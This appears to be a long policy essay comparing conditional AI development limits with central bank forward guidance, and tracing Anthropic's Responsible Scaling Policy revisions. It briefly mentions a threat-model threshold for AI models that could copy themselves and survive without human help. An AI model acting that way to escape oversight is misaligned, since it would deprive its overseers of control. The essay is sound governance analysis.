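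An example with invented numbers shows when an immediate limit on AI research is better than a trigger. Suppose the limit costs 1 unit a month, and the next 24 months carry a 10 per cent chance of a danger that becomes visible in month 18. Starting the limit now costs 24 units and, we assume, always prevents the harm. A trigger would start the same limit only in month 18, at a cost of 6 units, but auditors under pressure miss the danger half the time. Under the trigger, the limit has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.3 units, and a 5 per cent chance of the full loss remains. The immediate limit is better if that loss is greater than (24 − 0.3)/0.05 = 474 units, the cost of about 40 years of the limit.

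Anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone will consider the loss far greater than that. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues along these lines that the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to forget to start again.

But suppose the immediate limit also created a 5 per cent chance of an equal loss, because a less careful rival took the lead. The trigger would then be the better choice, however large the loss. The dispute is therefore less about what a slowdown would sacrifice than about whether rivals would use it to get ahead. Westover thinks that the United States leads China by several months, and that much Chinese progress depends on following American work. If so, slower progress at the American frontier would slow China too. *Agreements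 Have a Clock*, a modelling paper from November 2026, estimates that a leader pausing alone could do so for about 12 months before its follower overtook it, whether the period of rapid progress would otherwise last 18 months or 36. This result follows closely from the model's assumption that the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so it is no more reliable than that guess.

The two camps agree more than their essays suggest. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, even though its decisions will be contested, because he trusts the companies' judgement less. Amodei's waiting period would apply without any finding of danger. They disagree mostly about how much restraint should depend on such findings in the next year or two.

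### Conditional promises and ambiguous evidence

The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigns that mainly ask companies to stop by themselves and raise the alarm, a strategy he calls SURA (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). A promise to pause if others do seems easier to ask for, since a company doesn't have to act until that condition is met.

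In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) disputes that it is easier. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence, some of which depends on reasoning about how its rivals will behave, and companies seldom do this. For example, a rival may announce that it has stopped training while its staff still run small experiments. The company's executives would then have to decide whether this counts as a pause while their own project stands idle.

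Irving would reverse the order by having a company stop its capabilities research first, on terms that suit its own teams, and move the staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody followed, it would resume. The company would still have to judge whether others had followed, but by then it would have paused, and its rivals would have seen it make a real sacrifice. Westover similarly argues that promises to stop later are hard to believe and may take effect when too little time is left to negotiate.

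Verification would help with either order. Scientific American reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, and said the leading developers would have to join and credibly show that they had slowed. The computing disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose are meant to supply that evidence. With audited figures, "pause if others pause" could become "cut capabilities computing to 15 per cent within a month of two named rivals doing the same", which would leave much less to interpret.

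### Committing before the safety methods exist

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both assume that extra time will make AI safer. How much safer depends on how productive safety research will be, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who has to make two promises before finding out. The first is that risk will stay below a ceiling of about 1 per cent a month. The second is that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

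Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, getting from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts at nearly everything takes 18 months. A permitted delay of 12 months gives the developer 30 months in total. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times (2^5.8 is about 57). On the best guess about productivity, a developer that put all its computing into safety would need about 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total, which is within the 30 months available.

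If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its two promises. To keep both, it would need productivity of at least 17.2/30, or 57 per cent of the best guess. The real minimum is higher, because this figure leaves no computing for building the model.

The strategy that comes close to this minimum is to do the safety research first and then develop AI at the original speed. It works because computing capacity keeps growing. If capacity doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can run its original research programme with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research.

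The version that spends all the spare computing on safety has an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity for which it can keep both promises, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator knew that the best guess about productivity was right, it could choose a plan with 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent. Much of the difference comes from having to commit before knowing how well the safety methods will work.

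The 13 per cent figure also doesn't show how the loss is spread over time. Customers would get nothing for the first two years. Few companies could survive that, and any company facing it would press hard to change the rule.

Gan notes that the 75 per cent comes from a worked example, not from measurement. The model also leaves out the rival, and nobody can yet measure a monthly risk of catastrophe. The more durable result is that a cap on computing or a fixed waiting period makes the delay fairly predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, while a ceiling on risk limits the risk but lets the delay grow if safety research goes badly. Whoever writes a trigger could therefore state in advance which limit to relax, the one on delay or the one on risk, if both can't be kept. Otherwise the people bound by the trigger will decide when the deadline arrives, and a company losing money will probably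 prefer to relax the ceiling on risk.

### The response in Washington

Amodei's rivals Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella agreed with his September essay within hours, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, disagreed. President Trump rejected the plan the same month, and Parekh writes that Washington called it a hoax. Some outsiders had already doubted Anthropic's motives. When the company suggested its global mechanism in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down.

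The administration has supported some safeguards. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. Both are measures for sharing information, and neither requires a company to slow down.

Amodei's November principles also depart from the bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which would have stopped states from suspending models. He now wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies that comply with federal law to remain liable for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's overall safety standard badly inadequate.

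Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh notes in a second post. A pacing law would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Until then, the only waiting period in force is the 14 days Anthropic has set for itself.

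## Announcing conditions in public: central bank forward guidance

Anthropic's 14-day wait depends on a public statement that the company can withdraw at any time. Central banks have made similar statements for decades, telling the public what they expect to do with interest rates and, in some cases, which economic figures would make them reconsider. Economists call this forward guidance. Bond prices respond to it within minutes, so there is unusually good evidence about how people interpret conditional announcements.

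### Forecasts and promises

A central bank sets a very short-term interest rate, but a firm that borrows for several years pays a rate that depends on where lenders expect the short rate to go. Roughly,

n-year rate = average expected short rate over n years + a premium for uncertainty.

If lenders expect the short rate to be 0.25 per cent this year and 1.25 per cent next year, the two-year rate is 0.75 per cent plus the premium. A central bank that convinces them the short rate will stay at 0.25 per cent for both years lowers the two-year rate by half a point without changing the current short rate. This method became important after the 2008 financial crisis, when the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had already cut their short rates almost to zero.

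*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguished two kinds of guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, is a forecast of the economy and of what the central bank will probably do. Odyssean guidance is a public commitment. It is named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

In January 2012 the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, said that it expected exceptionally low rates until at least "late 2014". People could read this as a Delphic forecast that the economy would stay weak for almost three years, which is a reason to spend less, or as an Odyssean promise to keep rates low even after a recovery had begun, which is a reason to spend more. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) warned that people who heard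 that rates would stay low might cut their spending because they concluded that officials had become gloomier.

Whether guidance is a forecast or a promise, the bank will behave the same way as long as the economy develops as expected. Suppose a central bank normally raises rates when unemployment falls to 7 per cent, and expects that to happen in late 2014. If unemployment reaches 7 per cent in the middle of 2013, a bank that was only forecasting will raise rates, while one that promised to wait until late 2014 will hold off for another year and a half. By then the promise has already encouraged spending, so the bank is tempted to break it, which is the usual time-inconsistency problem. Campbell and colleagues note that only their reputation for accuracy and honesty binds central bankers to such promises.

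AI companies write similarly ambiguous sentences. "We expect to have stronger safeguards in place before our models reach this level" could be a forecast about safety research or a promise to hold the model back. The company and its readers may not discover that they disagree until a model reaches the level before the safeguards are ready.

### The Federal Reserve's thresholds, 2012 to 2015

In December 2012 the Committee replaced its date with numbers. According to the statement from the Federal Reserve (2012), it anticipated that near-zero rates would be appropriate "at least as long as" three conditions held:

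- unemployment was above 6.5 per cent;
- projected inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5 per cent, half a point above the Committee's goal;
- longer-term inflation expectations remained well anchored.

Charles Evans, who co-wrote the 2012 paper and was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, had proposed a similar idea, with thresholds of 7 per cent for unemployment and 3 per cent for inflation.

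The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2012) record the main argument for using numerical thresholds instead of dates. If the economy improved faster than expected, investors could work out that a rate rise had moved closer, whereas a date would stay the same until the Committee changed it. A few participants worried that people would read the thresholds as triggers for an immediate rise. The Committee's chairman, Ben Bernanke, later stressed that they were "thresholds, not triggers". When unemployment fell to 6.5 per cent, the Committee would consider raising rates but might decide not to.

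Unemployment was 7.7 per cent when the Committee adopted the thresholds, and it fell faster than expected, to 7.0 per cent by November 2013. Some of the fall came from people leaving the labour force because they were ageing or had given up looking for work, so the figure overstated the recovery. In December 2013 the Committee said it would probably keep rates near zero "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent. A reporter asked why it didn't pick another number. Bernanke replied, in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013), that once unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent the Committee also wanted to look at hiring, resignations, vacancies, long-term unemployment and wages, and that no single unemployment rate could stand in for all of them.

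On 19 March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 per cent, the Committee dropped its 6.5 per cent unemployment threshold and said it would instead use a wide range of information to assess progress towards maximum employment and 2 per cent inflation. The Federal Reserve (2014) said that this did not indicate any change in its intentions. One member, Narayana Kocherlakota, dissented because he thought the new wording weakened the credibility of the commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 per cent. Janet Yellen, who had succeeded Bernanke, defended the old threshold in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014). She said it had been easy to agree that the Committee was nowhere near its goal while unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, but that the judgement was harder closer to the goal and needed more indicators.

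Investors still wanted a number for how long rates would stay low. The new statement said they would stay low for "a considerable time" after the Fed stopped buying bonds, and at the same press conference Yellen suggested that this might mean around six months. The Washington Times (2014) reported a minor sell-off in New York while she was still speaking. The purchases ended in October 2014, and the Fed first raised rates 14 months later, on 16 December 2015, to a target range of 0.25 to 0.5 per cent (Federal Reserve, 2015).

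The Committee raised rates in December 2015, about 20 months after unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent in April 2014. This was consistent with its promise, which was only not to raise rates before unemployment reached the threshold. But the threshold was a poor guide to when rates would rise. The date it replaced, mid-2015, was only about six months early. The officials' own forecasts were also more accurate than the threshold. In projections the Federal Reserve published in December 2012, 13 of the 19 participants expected the first rise in 2015. They were right about the timing even though they were wrong about unemployment, because low inflation gave them a reason to wait that the unemployment figure didn't capture.

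### The Bank of England's 7 per cent

On 7 August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it did not intend to raise its main rate, Bank Rate, from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee defined three ways of using a condition:

| The Bank's term | What happens when the condition is met |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The Committee considers whether to raise rates |
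| Knockout | The rest of the guidance no longer applies |
| Trigger | The Committee raises rates at once, whatever the circumstances |

The Bank uses "trigger" only for a condition that would automatically raise rates, which is narrower than the general sense of a condition with an agreed response. The Committee rejected such triggers for every indicator, reasoning that no single number could summarise the economy. The 7 per cent figure was a threshold, and the agreed response to reaching it was a review, as with the indicators in the Thames flood plan.

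The guidance had three escape clauses, known as knockouts. It would lapse if the Monetary Policy Committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5 per cent in 18 to 24 months, if medium-term inflation expectations were no longer "sufficiently well anchored", or if a separate committee at the Bank judged that low rates threatened financial stability in a way regulators could not contain. Anyone could check the unemployment figure, which came from the national statistics office, but the knockouts depended on the judgement of the Bank's own committees. The Monetary Policy Committee did plan to use outside indicators to assess inflation expectations.

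The Bank chose unemployment after comparing several indicators by how well they reflected the economy, how likely they were to mislead, how reliable the data were and how easily the public would understand them. Growth in national output was a problem because the figures were often revised. Since 1993 the first published figures had shown annual growth rising above 3 per cent on four occasions, and statisticians had revised two of those away within six months. The latest figures showed five such occasions, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. A condition based on growth above 3 per cent would have been met when, according to later data, growth had not risen that high, and would have missed the times when it had. AI evaluations have a similar weakness if testers later find a better way to draw out an old model's abilities.

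Unemployment was rarely revised, but it was hard to predict. In the Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2013), the Committee thought unemployment was as likely to reach 7 per cent within its forecast period of about three years as after it. The forecast depended on productivity, which had been very weak since the crisis. If output per worker recovered, firms could meet rising demand without hiring many people. Productivity didn't recover, so firms hired more workers to meet demand. Almost half a million more people found work in the six months after the announcement, and unemployment fell to 7.1 per cent in the three months to November.

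On 12 February 2014 the Committee published new guidance for the period after unemployment fell to 7 per cent. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2014) estimated unused capacity in the economy at 1 to 1.5 per cent of national output. About half of that was unemployment above its sustainable level, which staff had revised down, and most of the rest was people who wanted to work longer hours. The Committee planned to use up this capacity over two to three years, and expected any interest rate rises to be gradual and to stop well below the old average of 5 per cent. Unemployment fell below the threshold that month, and the Bank of England (2014) confirmed in May that the original guidance no longer applied.

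### Failure, learning or a condition that worked

Critics thought the policy had collapsed. Buckley, in *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking*, wrote that the Bank, under its new governor Mark Carney, had gone from a conditional commitment back to weighing all the economic news as it came in. Analysts quoted by Johnstone (2014), in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance*, called the revised policy confusing. Central Banking's *Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision* had earlier criticised the Bank for reducing a complex decision to one indicator and giving no idea of what would follow the first rate rise.

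The forecast failed, because unemployment met the Bank's condition in about six months instead of about three years. But the Bank had tied its guidance to unemployment rather than to a date partly because it knew it might be wrong about productivity. The condition automatically brought the review forward to a time when officials had learned something important about the economy.

It also mattered that the response was only a review. If 7 per cent had been a trigger in the Bank's sense, rates would have risen in the spring of 2014, when inflation was already below 2 per cent. Inflation fell to zero by early 2015, largely because of an unexpected collapse in oil prices. The Bank's next move was a cut in August 2016, and Bank Rate did not go above 0.5 per cent until August 2018.

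Economists seem to have understood the difference. In a Reuters poll in January 2014, they expected unemployment to reach 7 per cent about 18 months earlier than they had previously forecast, but the first rate rise only six months earlier. They would also have answered this way if they had decided that the threshold was no longer much use for predicting rates. The most defensible conclusion is that the condition worked as written but was a weaker commitment than many listeners had supposed.

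The two central banks also acted differently as unemployment neared their thresholds. The Bank of England announced new guidance before unemployment fell below 7 per cent, but kept the old guidance in force until it did. The Fed dropped its threshold while unemployment was still above it. Neither raised rates early, so the difference had no practical effect. The difference would matter a good deal for an AI developer, because a company that dropped a threshold just before reaching it would remove a duty that was about to take effect.

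### What guidance did to expectations

Campbell and colleagues measured the effect of the Fed's words by building on a method developed by Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson. The method uses futures contracts, whose prices reflect the interest rates investors expect. If these prices change suddenly when the Committee publishes a statement, the change is probably a response to it, because little other news arrives at the same time. The researchers then separate the surprise about today's rate from the surprise about the path of future rates. Gürkaynak and colleagues used windows of 30 and 60 minutes, but Campbell and colleagues had to use daily prices, which are more affected by unrelated news.

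Investors reacted to surprises about the future path of interest rates both before the crisis and after it, when the Fed had little room left to change the current rate. On days when the Fed issued a statement, an unexpected rise of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) in expected rates raised two-year and five-year government bond yields by less than one basis point. A second method estimated the Fed's usual behaviour from quarterly data for 1996 to 2007 and treated announced departures from it as guidance. The effect under this method was about two basis points.

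Between 1994 and 2007, private economists responded to unexpected Fed guidance toward higher rates by lowering their forecasts of unemployment and raising their forecasts of inflation. A promise of higher rates should have had the opposite effect, because higher rates weaken the economy. Campbell and colleagues concluded that forecasters took the Fed's statements partly as news about the economy, so a substantial part of the guidance was Delphic. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) later compared these reactions with measures of the Fed's private information and found that Delphic guidance could fully explain them. Much of the movement in futures prices remained unexplained, which leaves room for some Odyssean guidance.

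The guidance's effect on the economy is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same recession without it. Using an economic model, Campbell and colleagues estimated that a plain interest-rate rule would have produced better results than the Fed's guidance in the first years after the crisis. From late 2011, after the Fed had begun to name dates, its guidance appears to have raised output and moved inflation closer to the goal. The improvement began more than a year before the Fed introduced the thresholds, so it is not evidence that numerical conditions work better than dates.

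The Bank of England relied on three surveys. The research firm Markit questioned 231 companies for one, and the Bank's own regional staff questioned 1,574 companies for another. The third covered 973 households.

| Response to the 2013 guidance | Companies (Markit) | Companies (Bank staff) | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rates to stay low for longer | 45% | 47% | 23% |
| Expected rates to rise sooner | 14% | 19% | 13% |
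| More confident | 58% | 74% | 15% |
| Less confident | 3% | 1% | 16% |

Among households, 79 per cent said they would do nothing differently, and only about a fifth could pick out the guidance from a list. Companies chose whether to take part, so those that follow economic policy may be over-represented. Markit also asked about the Bank's recent policies in general, not just its guidance. Still, the gap between companies and households is large. For an AI trigger, the well-informed company is comparable to a rival laboratory or an investor with staff who read safety frameworks closely. A trigger meant to change the general public's behaviour would need a much simpler message.

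### The promise of September 2020

Both central banks could keep these promises without much strain, because inflation stayed low after 2013 and they wanted to keep rates low anyway. Their record is therefore little evidence that they would keep a promise they wanted to break. The Fed's next promise did become hard to keep.

On 16 September 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Fed's rate-setting committee said it expected to keep rates near zero until employment had reached its maximum sustainable level, inflation had risen to 2 per cent, and inflation was on track to exceed 2 per cent moderately for some time. After a decade in which inflation had mostly been too low, the Fed wanted people to believe it would let inflation run a little high.

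The 2020 promise required all its conditions to be met together, whereas in 2012 any one condition could release the Committee. In 2012 a forecast of inflation above 2.5 per cent would have been enough, however high unemployment was. High inflation alone could not end the 2020 promise, although a general sentence in the statement allowed the Committee to adjust policy if risks to its goals emerged.

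In 2021 inflation rose far more than the Committee had expected. Consumer prices were 7.0 per cent higher in December than a year earlier. That month the Committee acknowledged that inflation had exceeded 2 per cent for some time, but said it still expected to hold rates near zero until the labour market reached maximum employment. It was also still buying bonds under separate guidance from December 2020, and wanted to finish before it raised rates. It began raising rates on 16 March 2022. Inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in June.

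The economists Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, argued in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (2023) that the guidance contributed to the delay. It had been written for a period when inflation was too low, and it gave the Fed no good way to respond when employment was below its goal and inflation was far above target. The Fed also had to slow its bond purchases before raising rates, which took months and made the problem worse.

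Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, partly defended forward guidance in May 2022. Once officials began to signal that they would tighten policy, markets moved before they did. The yield on two-year government bonds rose from about 0.25 per cent in late September 2021 to about 0.75 per cent in late December, which he considered equivalent to two ordinary rate rises. On this view, guidance had delayed the formal decision to tighten but had also brought forward some of its effects.

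Fed officials had also misjudged inflation. Through much of 2021 most of them expected it to fade once supply problems eased, so they would probably have waited to raise rates even if they had promised nothing. The Bank of England, which had made no comparable promise, raised rates in December 2021, only three months before the Fed, and British inflation still reached 11.1 per cent. The comparison is rough because Britain was more exposed to the rise in gas prices, but it suggests that the guidance delayed the Fed by months rather than years, and that the mistaken forecast did more harm than the guidance.

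The employment condition had no number, so the Committee could decide for itself when the condition had been met. In early 2022, with unemployment around 4 per cent, it decided that the labour market was strong enough. An unemployment threshold set too low could have delayed rate rises for longer or forced the Committee to break its commitment openly. In August 2025 the Fed dropped the aim of making up for past low inflation from its policy framework.

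The 2020 guidance, like the World Bank's pandemic insurance, required several conditions to be met at once, so a single lagging condition could delay the response. People who write AI triggers usually worry about the opposite fault, a condition that is too easy to escape.

### From one forecast to several scenarios

A central bank can also describe how it would respond to different futures without promising that any of them will happen. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has published forecasts of its interest rate since 2007, and they have often been wrong. In February 2022 it expected to start raising the rate in the second half of 2024. Russia invaded Ukraine two weeks later, inflation kept climbing, and the Riksbank raised the rate on 28 April 2022.

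A single path doesn't tell people what the bank would do if the forecast failed. The Riksbank's reports therefore also include alternative scenarios, for example with higher or lower inflation than in the main forecast, together with the interest-rate path that would go with each. With invented numbers, such a set of scenarios might look like this:

| Scenario | Inflation in a year | Policy rate in a year |
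|---|---|---|
| Weaker demand | 1% | 0.5% |
| Main forecast | 2% | 2% |
| Persistent inflation | 3% | 3.5% |

In the scenarios, each extra percentage point of inflation goes with an extra 1.5 points on the policy rate. If inflation comes in at 2.4 per cent, an investor can estimate a policy rate of about 2.6 per cent before the bank announces it. The estimate is good only if the cause of the inflation is similar to the one in the scenarios. A rise in oil prices that the bank expects to be temporary could also produce 2.4 per cent inflation, and the bank might then leave the rate unchanged, so the explanation attached to each scenario matters as much as its numbers.

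Bernanke recommended something similar for Britain in April 2024, in a review of the Bank of England's forecasting that the Bank had requested after the inflation of 2021 and 2022. The Bank's main forecast usually assumed that interest rates would follow the path expected by financial markets, whether or not its policymakers agreed. Readers had to infer any disagreement from the forecast. If it showed inflation ending up below 2 per cent, for example, policymakers probably thought the market's path was too high. The Bank also published fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as shaded bands, but not what might push the economy towards the edge of a band or what the Bank would do about it.

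Bernanke proposed that the Bank of England drop its fan charts, give less prominence to its central forecast and publish selected alternative scenarios. The scenarios would show the public how policymakers might react if the economy departed from the central forecast. He left open whether the Bank should also publish a forecast of its own interest rate, as the Riksbank does. That would be a bigger step, because people might take the forecast as a promise.

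The Bank of England's May 2025 report set out two scenarios alongside its main forecast. In one, uncertainty about the world economy led households and companies to spend less, and inflation fell faster. In the other, wages and prices kept pushing each other up while the economy's capacity grew more slowly, and inflation lasted longer. The first implied lower interest rates and the second higher ones. In May, five committee members voted to cut the rate by a quarter of a point, two wanted a half-point cut and two wanted no change. From November 2025 the minutes included a short statement by each member, so outsiders could see which risks each member took most seriously.

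Central bank forward guidance is the closest existing practice to using AI scenarios for policy. A developer or a government could publish three or four scenarios and state what it would expect to do about testing, security and release in each. Outsiders could then compare its later behaviour with what it had said for the scenario closest to events. Unlike a trigger, these statements would not be binding, and a company could always say that events had followed none of its scenarios. This approach would suit decisions for which nobody can yet write a good threshold, such as how to respond to a model whose research ability is growing quickly but unevenly.

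### Where AI developers are in a different position

A central bank controls the instrument it talks about. When the Fed decided to raise its rate in December 2015, the new range took effect the next day. An AI developer can stop a training run just as quickly, but keeping a promise to have certain safeguards ready depends on research that may fail.

A central bank also has no rival that gains when it keeps its word. If the Fed holds rates low for longer than it would like, the result is somewhat higher inflation at home, but no other institution starts issuing dollars. An AI developer that pauses may lose customers, staff and its technical lead to a company that made no promise. The temptation that Campbell and colleagues describe arises only because the central bank would now prefer a different policy. A developer faces that temptation as well as pressure from competitors.

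If-then commitments also differ from the central banks' promises because they require action once a threshold is crossed. A developer that crosses one and does nothing has broken its commitment. The thresholds of 2012 and 2013 instead ended a commitment to leave rates alone, so both central banks could keep leaving them alone after unemployment passed 6.5 and 7 per cent without breaking their word. That they passed these thresholds without difficulty is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would behave as well.

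Concern for reputation is also likely to constrain an AI developer less than a central bank. The Fed's committee meets eight times a year, and the same investors judge it on every decision, so a broken promise would make its next announcement less effective. A developer may reach a given danger point only once. If its leaders believe that whoever passes that point first will dominate the industry, they may value that dominance more than the trust they would lose by breaking their promise.

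## What happened when Anthropic's thresholds came into play

Anthropic has the fullest public record of AI triggers in use. Between September 2023 and July 2026 it published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the early versions it promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. By November 2026, when it declared it had met one of its most serious thresholds, it had replaced that promise with a much narrower one.

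### The 2023 design

The first version sorted models and precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stricter safeguards for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away, but it committed to writing the tests for each level by the time it developed models of the level below.

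According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic kept that commitment in the policy through two years of amendments. The summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

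The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to test its models often and strictly enough to leave a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) before they reached a dangerous level. In an example from a later version of the policy, computing power and methods each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts log 6 / log 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months. If progress is twice as fast, the buffer lasts about five months.

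Anthropic hoped the policy would push its staff to finish safeguards on time and encourage rivals to adopt similar rules. It also expected the evidence from a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act.

### Nine versions in three years

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with a pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; autonomy threshold becomes a "checkpoint"; six months between full assessments instead of three |
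| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two AI research thresholds instead of one; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to write the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | More precise definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | A trust that helps to oversee the company can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
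| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another revision of the AI research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted risk reports |

The autonomy threshold was the first to stop triggering stricter safeguards automatically. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have required those safeguards. Since October 2024, such a model has only required more evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and had since decided that this capability did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

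The 2024 rewrite followed a review of Anthropic's own compliance. The company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal. In two of the four cases, the new version relaxed the rule that the company had not met. It doubled the interval between assessments and dropped the fixed buffer.

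Anthropic lengthened the gap between tests because testing every three months had led to rushed work, and it dropped the fixed buffer because nobody could say precisely how large one should be. But a longer gap leaves less lead time, so the trigger should fire earlier to compensate, and without a fixed buffer outsiders could not check whether it did. Instead of setting a buffer, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required the company to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds, and left Anthropic to decide what counted as far enough.

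### The May 2025 activation

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The threshold concerned models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though it had no convincing argument that the risk was high either.

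The most important safeguards were classifiers, separate AI filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also limited exemptions to trusted users, paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and tightened security against theft of the model's weights. It had published its plans for these measures seven months earlier, in October 2024, so it did not have to design a response after the trigger fired.

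This is the best evidence in Anthropic's record that if-then commitments can work. The company credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and some rivals have since adopted similar ones. But ASL-3 was also an easy case, because the company could build the safeguards by itself, at what it called a reasonable cost, and keep selling the model.

Earlier that month, version 2.2 had also made the security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees were in a position to steal the weights. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made it long before it had to meet the standard.

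The safeguards also had a large gap, even though Anthropic had declared them active. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had left the filters off for eleven months in conversations with its own contractors. Whether this broke the policy may depend on whether contractors counted as trusted users, since the 2024 version allowed other controls for them.

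### What version 3.0 removed

By early 2026 the AI research thresholds were becoming difficult to apply. The lower one covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Crossing the threshold would have disrupted the work of these employees' colleagues.

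Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out two lists of safeguards for each capability threshold, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

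The lists differ greatly for automated AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold show that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be able to stop its own employees, including the chief executive, from misusing it. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development and have AI search them for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results. It does not promise that these steps will be enough.

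The new policy has three other main elements:

- a public roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments" but which Anthropic will grade itself on;
- a risk report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk;
- an outside review of any report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold, if the public version leaves out important information.

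These give outsiders more information. The roadmap has already led to some results. By April, Anthropic had launched the security research projects it listed there and set more detailed goals for them. But the chief executive and a designated officer still make the final decision about the risk. The board and the trust have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too.

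An appendix contains the only remaining commitments to delay, and they depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
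| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match the competitors' safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay |

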